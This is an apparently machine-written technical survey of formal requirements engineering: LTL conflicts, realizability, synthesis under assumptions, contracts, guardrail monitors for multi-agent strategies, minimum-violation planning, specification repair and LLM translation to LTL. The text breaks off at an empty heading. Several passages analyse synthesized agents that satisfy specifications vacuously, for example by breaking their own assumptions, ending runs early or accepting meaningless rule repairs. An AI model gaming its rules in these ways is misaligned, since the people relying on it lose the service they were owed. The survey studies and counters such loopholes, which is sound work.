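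The evidence that SemanticBC's results are readable is weaker than the evidence that it is fast. To support the readability claim, Xia and colleagues interpret results from two examples, an elevator and a cash machine, but they don't test whether engineers repair requirements faster. In the elevator example, however, the most useful condition came from the genetic search. In that condition, someone keeps calling the elevator but it never reaches the floor, which suggests a missing goal that every call eventually brings the elevator to the floor. SemanticBC found no condition it could write as a formula in four of the 15 cases. For the prioritised arbiter, it found 262, which is too many to read.

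A more recent approach uses a language model to explain the conflict. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) gives a model the rules, their formal meaning, a description of the system and the counterexamples from a checker. The model returns a scenario in ordinary language that triggers the conflict. The evaluation measured how long people took to repair conflicting rules, which tests usefulness more directly than inspecting formulas does.

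### Ranking conflicts by likelihood

Engineers who find several boundary conditions have to decide which to deal with first. They usually identify conflicts, assess how likely and how serious they are, and then resolve them. *ACoRe* (2023) automates the resolution stage. Assessment normally requires probabilities, which are often unavailable early in a project. In *Goal-Conflict Likelihood Assessment based on Model Counting* (2018), Degiovanni, Castro and colleagues proposed counting traces instead.

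Their program counts the traces of length k that satisfy the domain properties, and then those that also reach the boundary condition for the first time at step k. The likelihood is the second number divided by the first. Counting takes about a second, even with traces of 1,000 steps. To estimate severity, the program calculates the same ratio using only traces that satisfy a particular goal. The smaller the share that reaches the condition, the more severe the condition is for that goal.

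In the mine pump example, the share for F(h ∧ m) is 22% at length 1, 2% at length 10 and almost zero by length 50. The share for a second, more complicated condition settles at 6.2%. Degiovanni and colleagues therefore advise engineers to deal with the second condition first.

This advice is doubtful because the shares count only first occurrences. The share for any event with a steady chance of happening will fall as traces get longer, because in most of them the event has already happened. The shares for F(h ∧ m) at lengths 1 to 6 add up to about three quarters, which suggests that the coincidence usually comes early, not that it is rare.

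Luo and colleagues found a different problem with the complicated condition. It covers five situations, all starting with high water, no methane and the pump on. In four of them the pump is off at the next step, which breaks the flooding goal whether or not methane is present. Only the fifth, in which methane appears while the water is still high, is a real conflict. When they counted only that situation, the order reversed and F(h ∧ m) was more likely.

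The method also assumes that every trace allowed by the domain properties is equally likely. Without further information, this means that methane is present at half of all steps and that each step is independent of the others. For the refund agent, a supervisor would likewise approve something at half of all steps. Only one ten-step trace in 1,024 would contain no approval, so F r ∧ G ¬a would be rated very unlikely. But a real supervisor on holiday approves nothing for two weeks. A company that already handles refunds could get a better estimate by counting unapproved requests in its records.

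## Requirements that no agent can guarantee

The trace {r},{a},{p} proves that Q1 and Q2 are compatible, but it depends on approval from a supervisor whom the agent does not control. If approval never comes, which is the boundary condition from the previous section, the agent must break one of the two rules. Realizability is a stricter test than compatibility. A specification is realizable if the agent can satisfy it whatever everyone else does. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) explains that a satisfiable specification is enough for a system that controls everything, but a system that receives outside inputs needs a realizable one.

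### A game against the environment

We can treat a run as a game between the agent and its environment, which here consists of the customer and the supervisor. At each step, the environment decides whether r and a are true. The agent sees these values and then decides whether p and c are true. The four values make up one step of the trace. Play continues forever or, on finite traces, until the agent ends the run.

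An agent's strategy maps everything the environment has done so far to the agent's next choice. In *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) define a strategy as realizing a formula if it produces a satisfying trace against every environment strategy. Satisfiability requires only one satisfying trace, which may depend on the environment's cooperation.

Q1 and Q2 together are satisfiable but not realizable. The environment can request a refund at the first step and never approve anything. This forces the agent into the boundary condition, where it breaks a rule whether or not it pays. Ending the run early does not help, because the trace already contains the request. An environment plan that defeats every agent strategy is called a counterstrategy.

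Every unrealizable LTL specification has a counterstrategy. Aminof and colleagues derive this from the theorem that, in an infinite game, either the agent can guarantee a formula or the environment can guarantee its negation. So a program that finds a specification unrealizable can also show how the environment can prevent the agent from satisfying it.

The *Spectra Language & Spectra Tools User Guide* (2023), from Tel Aviv University's Software Modeling Lab, describes an elevator that must move exactly one floor at every step and eventually reach any requested floor. In the counterstrategy, the environment keeps changing the request to a floor that the elevator cannot reach in one step. This points to a missing assumption that a request stays in place until the elevator answers it. Adding that assumption makes the specification realizable. The tools can also find an unrealizable core, a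 minimal set of requirements that no strategy can guarantee together. Here the core is the movement rule and the duty to answer requests.

### What the agent may assume

The refund agent needs a similar assumption. If we assume that the supervisor eventually approves something, the specification becomes

F a → (Q1 ∧ Q2)

This is realizable. The winning strategy is to make no payment before the first approval, to pay at the step of that approval if a request is outstanding, and to pay immediately whenever a later request arrives. If approval never comes, the assumption is false, so the implication holds, and the agent still obeys Q2 because it never pays.

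The weaker assumption F r → F a also works. It means that if anyone ever requests a refund, approval comes at some point. Its negation, F r ∧ G ¬a, is the boundary condition for Q1 and Q2, so the assumption rules out exactly the circumstance that makes the two rules conflict.

Neither assumption limits how long the customer waits. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith, 2018) proves that if an LTLf specification is realizable without assumptions, some strategy always finishes within a fixed number of steps. Under an assumption such as F a, there may be no such number, because the supervisor can approve one step after any limit we choose.

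Choosing an assumption takes judgement, because many assumptions can make the same specification realizable. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a hardware controller that must grant every request at some later step but may not grant anything in the step after a cancel signal or another grant. The environment can make this impossible by sending "cancel" at every step. It is enough to assume that after each request, the cancel signal eventually pauses unless a grant has come first. The stronger assumption that "cancel" never comes would also work, but a controller built on it could ignore the signal.

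There may also be no single weakest assumption. Suppose a system must either keep an output on until signal 1 arrives or keep it off until signal 2 arrives. Assuming that signal 1 will arrive is enough to guarantee this, and so is assuming that signal 2 will. Assuming only that at least one of them will arrive is not enough. Every such sequence of signals has a correct sequence of outputs, but the system must set its output at the first step, before there is any way to tell which signal will arrive.

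### Solving the game on an automaton

To synthesize a winning strategy, a program translates the specification into a deterministic automaton and then lets the two players move through its states. With a nondeterministic automaton, choosing the right transition can require knowing how the run will continue, as it can in an MDP.

The five-state product from the section on intersection is enough for Q1 and Q2 on finite traces. The agent wins if it can reach an accepting state and end the run there.

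| State before the step | Hardest move for the agent | Best reply | Can the agent win from here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing owed, waiting (start) | request, no approval | wait, and owe a payment | no |
| owed, waiting | no approval | wait, and still owe it | no |
| nothing owed, approved | request | pay | yes |
| owed, approved | any | pay | yes |
| broken | any | none | no |

The program works backwards. It first collects the two "approved" states, from which the agent can reach an accepting state in one step whatever the environment does. It then adds any state from which the agent can force the game into an accepting state or a collected state, and repeats this until it finds no more. Here it finds none to add, because the environment can always withhold approval. The start state is not in the collection, so the specification is unrealizable, and the environment's moves in the first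 two rows are the counterstrategy.

For LTL on infinite traces, the usual choice is a deterministic parity automaton. It gives each state a number and, in one common version, accepts a run if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. Chatterjee and colleagues build this automaton in the classical way, from a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, and then split each state into a move for the environment and a move for the system.

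The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that an algorithm can solve it in time doubly exponential in a polynomial of the formula's length, and that every algorithm needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. Camacho and colleagues note that LTLf synthesis has the same worst-case complexity but is much easier in practice. Satisfiability is only PSPACE-complete, so requiring a guarantee against every environment makes the problem considerably harder.

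Many tools avoid the translation by restricting the formulas. In GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", a specification has the form

(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ G F e₁ ∧ … ∧ G F eₘ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ G F g₁ ∧ … ∧ G F gₙ)

The left side contains assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains the system's guarantees. On each side, θ describes the start, ρ restricts each step given the one before, and the remaining conditions must hold infinitely often. The propositions and step rules already define the game's states and moves, so a program doesn't have to build a deterministic automaton from an arbitrary formula. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) states that solving such a game takes time quadratic in the size of its state space.

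The state space still doubles with each added yes-or-no proposition. Thirty propositions give about a billion states, so tools usually represent large sets of states with compact formulas rather than listing every state.

The refund requirements fit this form if the program stores a little history. The Spectra library expresses "response" with a two-state automaton that must return to its first state infinitely often. This is the automaton for Q1. Q2 and Q3 become step rules once the state records whether an approval or a closure has occurred. "Eventually approved" then means that "approved so far" is true infinitely often, and Q4 can be expressed the same way.

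### Winning by breaking the assumption

An implication is also true when its left side is false, so an agent can satisfy a specification by making an assumption fail. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and who can then keep the promise by injuring a player.

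The refund agent runs into this problem once we add Q3 and Q4. Q1 and Q3 conflict if a customer asks for a refund at or after closure. We could assume that this never happens, G(c → G ¬r), but the agent can make that assumption false. The environment chooses r before the agent chooses c, so when a request arrives, the agent can close the case in the same step. The implication is then true whatever happens next, even though the customer gets nothing.

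The agent can now win every game by closing the case at the first step and never paying. This works because the assumption is false if a customer ever asks for a refund, and all four requirements hold if nobody asks.

Chatterjee and colleagues, like Aminof and colleagues, accept an assumption only if the environment can guarantee it whatever the agent does. This rules out assuming F p, for example, since the agent could falsify it by never paying. But it allows the closure assumption, which the environment can guarantee, but only by never requesting a refund, because any request before closure gives the agent a chance to close the case in the same step. An agent that prepares only for environments that guarantee the assumption therefore never has to pay anyone.

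Rewriting the assumption solves this. The new version, G(c → X G ¬r), bans requests only after the closing step. We also assume F a, meaning that approval eventually comes, and G F ¬r, meaning that steps without requests keep occurring. The agent can no longer make any of these assumptions false. If it closes the case in the same step as a request, the assumptions can still hold, but it now owes a payment that Q3 forbids. It succeeds by waiting for approval, paying what is owed and closing the case at a later step with no request. The agent could still close the case before anyone writes in, but starting each case's trace with a request removes this loophole.

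A check called well-separation looks for such flaws more systematically. The Spectra guide calls an environment well-separated if there is no reachable state from which the system can force it to violate its assumptions. The guide's example assumes that a robot will always eventually find a station and that its position relative to a station does not change while its motor is off. If the robot keeps its motor off while away from a station, the two assumptions cannot both hold. The tool reports them as the core of the problem. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a related tool that shows the user the positions from which the system can force a violation. For the refund agent, such a check has to include positions halfway through a step, because the agent can force a violation after the request and before its own reply.

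### Changing what counts as a win

Other remedies keep the assumptions and change the conditions for winning. Many GR(1) tools use a stricter reading of the implication, under which the system must obey its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment obeys its safety assumptions. Bloem and colleagues give the example of an environment that must keep sending requests but may not repeat one before a grant. By never granting anything, the system forces the environment to break one of these two assumptions. If the system must grant each request at the next step, the stricter reading prevents this, because the system breaks its own rule first. If it only has to grant each request eventually, no single step breaks the rule, so the system can again win by never granting anything.

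Majumdar and colleagues found that Slugs, a GR(1) tool, produces such strategies for a simple robot problem. A robot and a moving obstacle share a six-cell maze, and both must pass through the middle to get from one end to the other. The robot must keep visiting two opposite corners and may assume that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. In Slugs's strategy, the robot moves into one of the obstacle's target corners, or into the middle passage, and stays there forever. The obstacle can then no longer satisfy the assumption, so the robot wins without completing its task.

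To prevent this, Majumdar and colleagues require a strategy to be non-conflicting, which means that at every point in every run, the environment must still be able to fulfil its recurring assumptions. With this condition, their algorithm makes the robot wait for the obstacle to pass and then take its turn. No LTL formula can express this condition, just as none can express the supervisor's ability to cancel. The algorithm is somewhat more complicated than the standard one, but its worst-case complexity is also quadratic.

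On finite traces, the agent can avoid its goal even more easily, by ending the run early. In an example by Camacho and colleagues, a vacuum robot must clean two rooms without vacuuming near the cat, and it may assume that the cat eventually leaves each room. If the robot ends the run after one step, the cat has not had time to leave both rooms, so the assumption is false on that trace and the robot meets its specification without cleaning anything. The refund agent could abuse F a in the same way by ending the run before the supervisor replies. The remedy is to evaluate the assumption over the infinite trace that would follow if the environment kept going, while still evaluating the agent's goal over the finite run. The robot then can't make the assumption false by stopping early, so it has to wait for the cat to leave.

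An assumption can also fail through no fault of the agent, and the agent then satisfies a plain implication whatever it does next. Bloem and colleagues give the example of an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes. If a 100th plane arrives, a system that satisfies only the implication may stop serving planes altogether. They survey methods that keep a system useful in such cases, including strategies for which no alternative succeeds in all the same cases and at least one more. Waiting for approval and then paying is such a strategy for Q1 and Q2, because it succeeds whenever any strategy could, although success is not guaranteed.

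### Checking a system in parts

For many agents, other programs are part of the environment. Suppose a second agent, the reviewer, now decides on approvals instead of the supervisor. Verifying both agents as one system may take too much computation, and different teams may have built them. Each team can instead check its own component against an assume-guarantee contract, a pair (A, G) in which A describes what the component may rely on and G describes what it must deliver. *Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Compositional Testing*, a chapter in a Caltech thesis, gives the standard definition, under which a component implements the contract if every trace it can produce satisfies G or violates A.

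To combine two contracts, we first replace each guarantee with A → G, which does not change which components implement it. The combined guarantee is G₁ ∧ G₂, and the combined assumption is

(A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬(G₁ ∧ G₂)

This formula shows what the pair still needs from the outside world once each component has done its part for the other.

| | Reviewer | Payment agent | What the pair still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
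| One-way | assumes nothing, guarantees G(r → F a) | assumes G(r → F a), guarantees Q1 ∧ Q2 | nothing |
| Circular | assumes F p, guarantees F a | assumes F a, guarantees F p | F a ∨ F p |

In the one-way case, the reviewer eventually approves after every request, which is all the payment agent needs. The two separate proofs together show that the whole system satisfies Q1 and Q2.

In the circular case, the reviewer waits for a payment before approving, and the payment agent waits for an approval before paying. Each implements its contract, but neither ever acts. The problem is visible in the combined contract, which still assumes that somebody approves or pays, although only these two components can do so.

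Circular reasoning is sound for safety rules if each component obeys its rule at every step so long as the other has obeyed its own at all earlier steps. Neither can then be the first to break a rule, so neither ever does. This argument does not apply to "eventually" requirements, because there is no first step at which a component fails one. As the waiting pair shows, two components can each be proved correct under the assumption that the other meets its specification, yet fail to satisfy both specifications together. Bloem and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that such components will always satisfy both, though the synthesis method they describe avoids the problem by separately requiring the two components to satisfy both specifications jointly.

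A joint test has the opposite weakness: it may show only that a component works with one partner. In another of their examples, one process must send a signal infinitely often but never twice in a row, and a second process must repeat each signal one step later. If the first sends a signal every third step, the second can pass a joint test by following that schedule without reading the signal. It will fail when someone replaces the first process with a correct one that uses a different schedule. A second process that reads the signal works with every correct partner.

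### Several agents whose strategies nobody can inspect

Contracts restrict traces, but a manager of several independent agents may want to restrict the strategies they choose. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis*, presented at the 2026 KR conference on knowledge representation, develop a method for this. It does not need access to the inside of any agent, so the agents may be learned models. The manager gives each agent a set of permitted strategies:

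- Enforce(φ) contains the agent's strategies that guarantee φ whatever the others do.
- Enforce(φ, Θ) contains those that guarantee φ provided that every other agent uses a strategy from the set that Θ assigns to it.

These expressions can be nested, so one agent can rely on another agent's goal and on that agent's assumptions about others. The assumptions can also be wrong, for example when a manager knows that an agent has misjudged a colleague.

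The method can verify that a global objective holds whichever permitted strategies the agents choose. For each agent, a program builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that at least one of that agent's permitted strategies could produce. It then intersects these automata with an automaton for the negated objective. If the intersection accepts no traces, the objective is verified.

Suppose the customer may do anything, the reviewer must enforce G(r → F a), and the payment agent must enforce Q1 ∧ Q2 while relying on the reviewer. Then Q1 ∧ Q2 passes the check. If the reviewer may instead use any strategy but the payment agent still relies on it, the check finds a counterexample in which a customer asks for a refund, no approval comes and the payment agent waits forever.

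The same automata can be used to assign responsibility while the agents are running. For each agent, the program builds a "guardrail" automaton that reads the run and raises an alarm once none of the agent's permitted strategies could have produced its moves so far. The agent's latest move is then to blame, because before that move at least one permitted strategy still matched the agent's behaviour, and following it would have kept the agent within its specification whatever the other agents did.

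A move can be a violation even if the run ends up satisfying the rules. Suppose the payment agent must enforce Q1 and Q3 without any assumptions about the customer. It can do this by paying after each request and never closing the case. If it produces {r},{p},{c}, the guardrail raises an alarm at the closure, because the customer could still ask again. If the customer never does, the trace satisfies both rules, but the agent had no way to ensure that.

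Guardrails detect only violations that become certain after finitely many steps, so they do not catch an agent that must enforce F p (eventually p) but never makes p true. The method also has high worst-case complexity, since checking the global objective is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as ordinary synthesis, and a guardrail can have doubly exponentially many states.

The method does not allow a set of permitted strategies to depend on itself, directly or through another agent. Suppose the reviewer and the payment agent both want F a ∧ F p, and each relies on the other to use a strategy that enforces this goal. If we start by allowing both agents every strategy, neither can guarantee the goal alone, so both sets become empty. Neither agent then has a partner strategy to guard against, so every strategy counts as enforcing the goal and both sets become full again. The calculation alternates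 between empty and full sets forever.

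## Resolving a conflict: priorities, weaker requirements and least violation

If a customer asks for a refund and the supervisor never approves anything, the agent must break either Q1 (a payment after every request) or Q2 (no payment before the first approval). Someone then has to decide which rule to relax, and there are four main ways to do this.

| Option | Example | What the agent does if approval never comes |
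|---|---|---|
| Drop a requirement | Remove Q1 | It does not pay |
| Weaken a requirement | Replace Q1 with F a → Q1 | It does not pay |
| Rank the requirements | Put Q2 above Q1 | It does not pay, which counts as breaking Q1 |
| Strengthen the assumptions | Assume F r → F a | Anything, because the assumption is false |

Dropping Q1 has the same effect here as weakening it, but only the weakened version still requires the agent to pay when approval comes. A stronger assumption helps only if someone can make it true, for example by naming a deputy for when the supervisor is away.

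### Correction sets

An unsatisfiable core shows which requirements clash, but not which to remove. A minimal correction set is a set of requirements whose removal makes the rest compatible, while removing only some of them would not. The remaining requirements are compatible exactly when they contain no complete core, so a correction set must include at least one member of every minimal core. The minimal correction sets are those that would no longer do this if any member were left out.

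*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Dinner and the match both take up the evening, so they form the only minimal core. There are two minimal correction sets, one containing only dinner and the other only the match. Shopping is in neither, so giving it up would not resolve the conflict.

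The payment freeze had two minimal cores once we added the rule F p: one with Q1, the freeze and F r, and one with the freeze and F p. This gives three minimal correction sets:

- the freeze
- Q1 and F p
- F r and F p

The company can't choose the last one, because F r describes what customers do. Lifting the freeze removes the fewest rules, but the company may care more about the freeze than about the other two rules together. In the parent's case, if the match is worth 3 points, dinner 2 and shopping 1, giving up dinner is best.

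Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether people make better choices when they can ask about conflicts and corrections in their own words. In the study, 131 people worked on a harder version of the parent's afternoon, with 19 goals, 224 minimal cores and 313 minimal correction sets. They had 15 minutes to find a feasible set of goals worth as many points as possible. One group chose from fixed questions and got template answers, while the other could chat with a language model that passed questions to the same conflict checker.

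Out of a possible 27 points, the chat group scored 20.8 on average and the template group 20.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. The chat group rated its explanations as significantly more helpful. People in that group who asked more questions tended to score higher, but this may only mean that more motivated people did both. Every participant had access to explanations, so the study compares two ways of presenting them and does not test whether they help. Fouilhé and colleagues rely on an earlier study for that.

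### Planning for the least violation

A planner can also keep all the requirements and look for the run that violates them least. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, give each requirement a reward, which a run earns only if it satisfies the whole formula. Their planner finds a run with the highest total reward in four steps:

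1. Describe the robot and its surroundings as a graph with finitely many states, each labelled with the propositions true in it.
2. Translate each requirement into a generalised Büchi automaton. Add a rejecting state where necessary, so that the automaton can keep reading after its requirement has failed.
3. Combine these into one automaton that works in rounds. In each round it chooses which requirements to claim and collects their rewards, but it can finish the round only after visiting every accepting set of each claimed requirement.
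4. Build the product of this automaton and the graph, and search for a reachable cycle with the highest reward in a round.

A run that violates a requirement visits at least one of that requirement's accepting sets only finitely often, so it collects that reward only finitely many times. This method takes one search, whereas checking every subset of n requirements separately could take 2ⁿ. The combined automaton can still be very large.

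In the paper's example, vehicles have to rescue three captured units. Each rescue earns 10 points and each vehicle brought home earns 1. The vehicles cannot rescue all three, so the planner sacrifices a vehicle to rescue two units.

Adding up rewards lets several minor requirements outweigh a major one. If three requirements are worth 3, 2 and 2, a planner that must choose between the first and the other two will break the first. A lexicographic order prevents this by comparing runs on the most important requirement first, and on the next one only if they tie. Tůmová and colleagues point out that rewards that are powers of two have the same effect. With rewards of 4, 2 and 1, the first requirement is worth more than the other two together.

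### Measuring how badly a run breaks a rule

Powers of two work only if each requirement is simply satisfied or violated. But a car that spends two seconds in the wrong lane breaks the rule less badly than one that stays there for an hour. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, measure the difference by asking how much of the run we would have to erase before the rest obeyed the rule:

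violation = weight of the rule × smallest number of steps to erase

For a moving car, the measure of violation is the duration of the erased steps instead of their number. To compute the violation, a planner can let the rule's automaton ignore a step. The automaton then stays in the same state, and the planner adds the rule's weight to the violation.

This measure works better for prohibitions than for duties. If the agent never closes the case, erasing steps can't add the closure that Q4 requires. The only option is to erase every step, because the empty trace satisfies every rule by convention. The measured violation therefore grows with the length of the run.

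Reyes Castro and colleagues sort traffic rules into classes, compare the classes lexicographically and add up violations within each class. Staying off the pavement comes first, then not crossing solid lines. The lowest class contains the rules against driving in the wrong direction, with weight 1, and crossing a dotted line, with weight 10 per crossing. In one simulation, a car had to pass two obstacles in its lane. It returned to its lane between them when the dotted-line rule was left out, but with the rule it stayed in the wrong lane until it had passed both, for a total violation of 84.1 instead of 87.4. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses the same combination of a hierarchy and weights.

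The car must reach its destination even if it has to break rules, so the task outranks every rule. If we made Q1 the refund agent's task and Q2 a rule, the agent would pay without approval no matter how much weight we gave Q2.

Suppose instead that both are rules, with weight 5 for Q2 and 1 for Q1. A customer asks for the same refund at seven different steps, and approval never comes.

| Behaviour | Steps to erase for Q2 | Steps to erase for Q1 | Weighted sum |
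|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Pay once, after the last request | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The weighted sum ranks paying higher. A lexicographic order with Q2 first ranks never paying higher, because it compares the two behaviours on Q1 only if they tie on Q2. With fewer than five requests, the two methods would agree. A customer can therefore get an unapproved refund under the weighted sum by asking often enough. A larger weight for Q2 raises the number of requests needed, but no fixed weight removes the problem if runs can be arbitrarily long. Tůmová and colleagues assign rewards to whole formulas, so repeated requests would make no difference under their method.

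Both methods also require knowing that approval will never come, but a real agent knows only that it has not come yet. Tůmová and colleagues leave environments that change to future work. One practical solution is to set a deadline after which the agent treats a missing approval as a refusal.

### Repairing the formulas automatically

Rewriting a requirement makes the exception explicit. In the mine pump, the two goals conflict when high water (h) and methane (m) occur together. In 2001 Emmanuel Letier proposed two repairs:

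- G((h ∧ ¬m) → X on): high water requires the pump only if there is no methane.
- G((m ∧ ¬h) → X ¬on): methane requires the pump to be off only if the water is not high.

Each repair replaces one goal and keeps the other. The first accepts a risk of flooding and the second a risk of explosion.

*ACoRe* searches for such repairs automatically. It starts from the goals, the domain properties and a list of known boundary conditions. It then creates new versions of the goals by changing an operator or proposition, or by moving part of one goal into another. It scores each candidate on four measures:

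- whether the new goals are consistent with each other and with the domain properties
- the share of the boundary conditions that are now compatible with the goals
- how few edits turn the old text into the new one
- how much the permitted behaviour overlaps: the number of traces that satisfy both versions, divided by the number that satisfy at least one

The tool was tested on 25 specifications, with up to 1,000 candidates per run. Its two genetic algorithms returned at least one repair for every specification, and usually only a few. Eight of the specifications had a published repair, and the tool found an equivalent or more general one for three of them, including the mine pump. The other five show that removing the listed conflicts often isn't enough to recover what an engineer intended. The lists may be part of the problem, since they came from the genetic search that Xia and colleagues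 criticised.

*ACoRe* also doesn't require a repair to be realizable. Suppose it replaced Q2 with F a → Q2, so that the approval rule applies only if approval eventually comes. The agent could then pay when approval never comes, which removes the conflict. But on infinite traces the supervisor can wait until the agent pays and approve afterwards, which makes the agent break the new rule. Weakening Q1 to F a → Q1 avoids this, because the agent can wait for approval before paying.

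### The smallest change to an automaton

Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014), in *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, revise the automaton instead of the formula. When a system cannot produce any trace the automaton accepts, they look for the smallest change to the automaton that makes it accept one of the system's traces. They only allow deleting conditions from transitions, and they measure the size of a revision by the number of conditions deleted.

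In a system where a customer makes a request and approval never comes, we could resolve the conflict between Q1 and Q2 by revising the product automaton in either of two ways. The transition from "owed, waiting" to "nothing owed, approved" requires approval and payment. If we delete the approval condition, the agent can pay without approval. The start state has a transition back to itself for a step with no request, approval or payment. If we delete "no request", the agent can ignore the customer. Each revision deletes one condition, so counting deleted conditions gives no reason to prefer either.

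Finding the smallest revision is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is hard because a deleted condition counts only once, even if a run uses the changed transition many times. The number of deletions a route needs therefore depends on which deletions its parts share.

Kim and colleagues adapt a standard shortest-path algorithm, which keeps only one smallest set of deletions for each state. In one of their examples, two routes lead to the same state, one deleting conditions 1 and 2 and the other 1 and 3. The algorithm keeps the first route. The rest of the path requires deleting 3 and 4, so this route needs four deletions in total, while the other would have needed three. In most of their experiments, the algorithm still found the smallest revision.

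### When a repair removes the purpose

A repair can remove a conflict by making a requirement meaningless. Changing one letter in Q1 gives G(r → F r), which is always true because the present counts as part of the future. The agent then never has to pay anyone, and the conflict with Q2 disappears.

*ACoRe*'s measures would rate this repair highly. It is consistent, resolves the conflict and changes only one letter. It would also score well on overlap in behaviour. The tool represents infinite traces as finite blocks of steps, and counts the blocks that satisfy the formula when the trace loops back to some point in the block. If a block contains a payment, repeating the whole block produces payments forever, which satisfies Q1. With blocks of ten steps, more than 99% of those that satisfy Q2 can also satisfy Q1 in this way, so the overlap measure barely distinguishes the meaningless repair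 from the original.

The usual reply is that repairs are only proposals. *ACoRe* leaves the choice to an engineer, and Kim and colleagues want a robot to offer its user several feasible plans. Letting a person choose is a reasonable safeguard if they can see what each proposal would change, but a formula and a similarity score may not show this. It gives no protection when an agent repairs its own rules during a run and nobody reviews the result.

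The inclusion test can make the review easier because it returns runs that the new rules allow and the old ones forbid. To see whether a repair affects approved refunds, we can also require F a, which limits the test to runs where approval eventually comes. For the repair G(r → F r), the test returns runs such as {r},{a}, in which the supervisor approves the refund but the customer never gets the money. For the repair F a → Q1, it returns none, because that repair changes only what happens when approval never comes.

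## Getting formulas from ordinary language

The checks described so far compare formulas with each other or with a system's behaviour, but they cannot compare a formula with what its author meant. Suppose someone wants Q1 (a payment after every request) but forgets the G and writes r → F p, which covers only a request at the first step. This formula is compatible with Q2 to Q4, and the normal run {r},{a},{p},{c} satisfies all four. But so does a run with one empty step followed by {r},{c}, in which the customer never gets the money. The risk of missing such an error is greater when a language model writes the formulas and the person who knows the requirement cannot read them.

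### One sentence, several formulas

Even a careful translator has to make choices, because ordinary sentences leave out details that a formula must specify. *LTLGuard* gives the example "every request is followed by a grant", where the grant could come at the same step, the next step or any later step. The usual "response" formula, which has the same form as Q1, allows the grant at the same step or any later one. Here g means "a grant happens now".

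| Formula | When the grant must come | {r,g} | {r},{g} | {r},{ },{g} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(r → g) | same step | true | false | false |
| G(r → X g) | next step | false | true | false |
| G(r → X F g) | any later step | false | true | true |
| G(r → F g) | same step or later | true | true | true |

No two of these formulas are equivalent, and each is consistent.

The sentence "after p, always q", where p and q are any statements, has at least two readings. In G(p → G q), q must hold from the step of p onwards. In G(p → X G q), it must hold only from the next step. For "after closure, no payments", Q3 forbids a payment in the same step as the closure, while G(c → X G ¬p) allows it. On finite traces, the version with X has the same flaw as the DECLARE rule about neighbouring tasks. No run may end with a closure, so even {r},{a},{p},{c} breaks it.

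### How language models translate

*LTLGuard* is designed for small models that a company can run on its own machines. It combines four techniques:

1. **Retrieved examples.** A program represents the sentence as a list of numbers and uses it to find the most similar sentences in a library of 137 sentence–formula pairs. The library uses placeholders instead of names, so that matches depend on the structure of the sentence. The best matches go into the prompt.
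2. **Restricted decoding.** A language model writes its output in small pieces called tokens. At each point, a program blocks the tokens that the grammar of LTL does not allow there.
3. **Parser feedback.** If the result is still not a valid formula, the parser's error message goes back to the model.
4. **Consistency check.** If the BLACK solver finds a contradiction, the unsatisfiable core goes to the engineer and back to the model.

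The first test ran four models on 70 sentences with known formulas. Each cell below gives the percentage of valid formulas, then the percentage equivalent to the expected formula.

| Model | Model alone | With grammar in the prompt and restricted decoding | The same plus retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.7 / 68.5 | 97.1 / 50.0 | 95.7 / 75.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 51.4 / 31.4 | 85.7 / 27.1 | 92.8 / 67.1 |
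| Mistral 7B | 10.0 / 7.1 | 15.7 / 5.7 | 87.1 / 38.5 |
| Phi-3-mini 4B | 47.1 / 24.2 | 55.7 / 15.7 | 90.0 / 60.0 |

With the grammar in the prompt and restricted decoding, all four models wrote more valid formulas but fewer correct ones. The grammar text probably caused the drop in correctness, since adding it alone reduced both validity and correctness for every model. Retrieved examples improved correctness by far the most. The best result, 78.6% for Qwen, came from combining restricted decoding, examples and parser feedback without the grammar text.

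The second test used 36 hard sentences from *nl2spec* (2023), an interactive translation tool. Qwen translated 75.0% of them correctly, but 15 had the same structure as an example in the library. Without those examples, accuracy fell to 50.0%, although 97.2% of the formulas were still valid. If plausible readings other than the benchmark's also count as correct, the drop is smaller, from 77.8% to 63.9%.

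The sentence "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" shows how the examples affect the model's answer. It could be about steps where a and b are both false, or steps where at least one of them is. The benchmark's reference answer uses the second meaning. The model gave that meaning only when the library contained a near-copy of the sentence, and otherwise gave the first. When the researchers changed the formula stored with the near-copy, the model's answer changed too. A company could use this to enforce its own conventions, but the model would also copy any mistakes in the library.

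Other systems have the model produce LTL indirectly. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) have it write requirements in FRETish, a restricted form of English with fixed fields for things like the triggering condition and the timing. A conventional program then turns each completed sentence into a formula. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) have the model complete a Python program that builds the formula, and report that this substantially improves performance.

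### How often the translation is right

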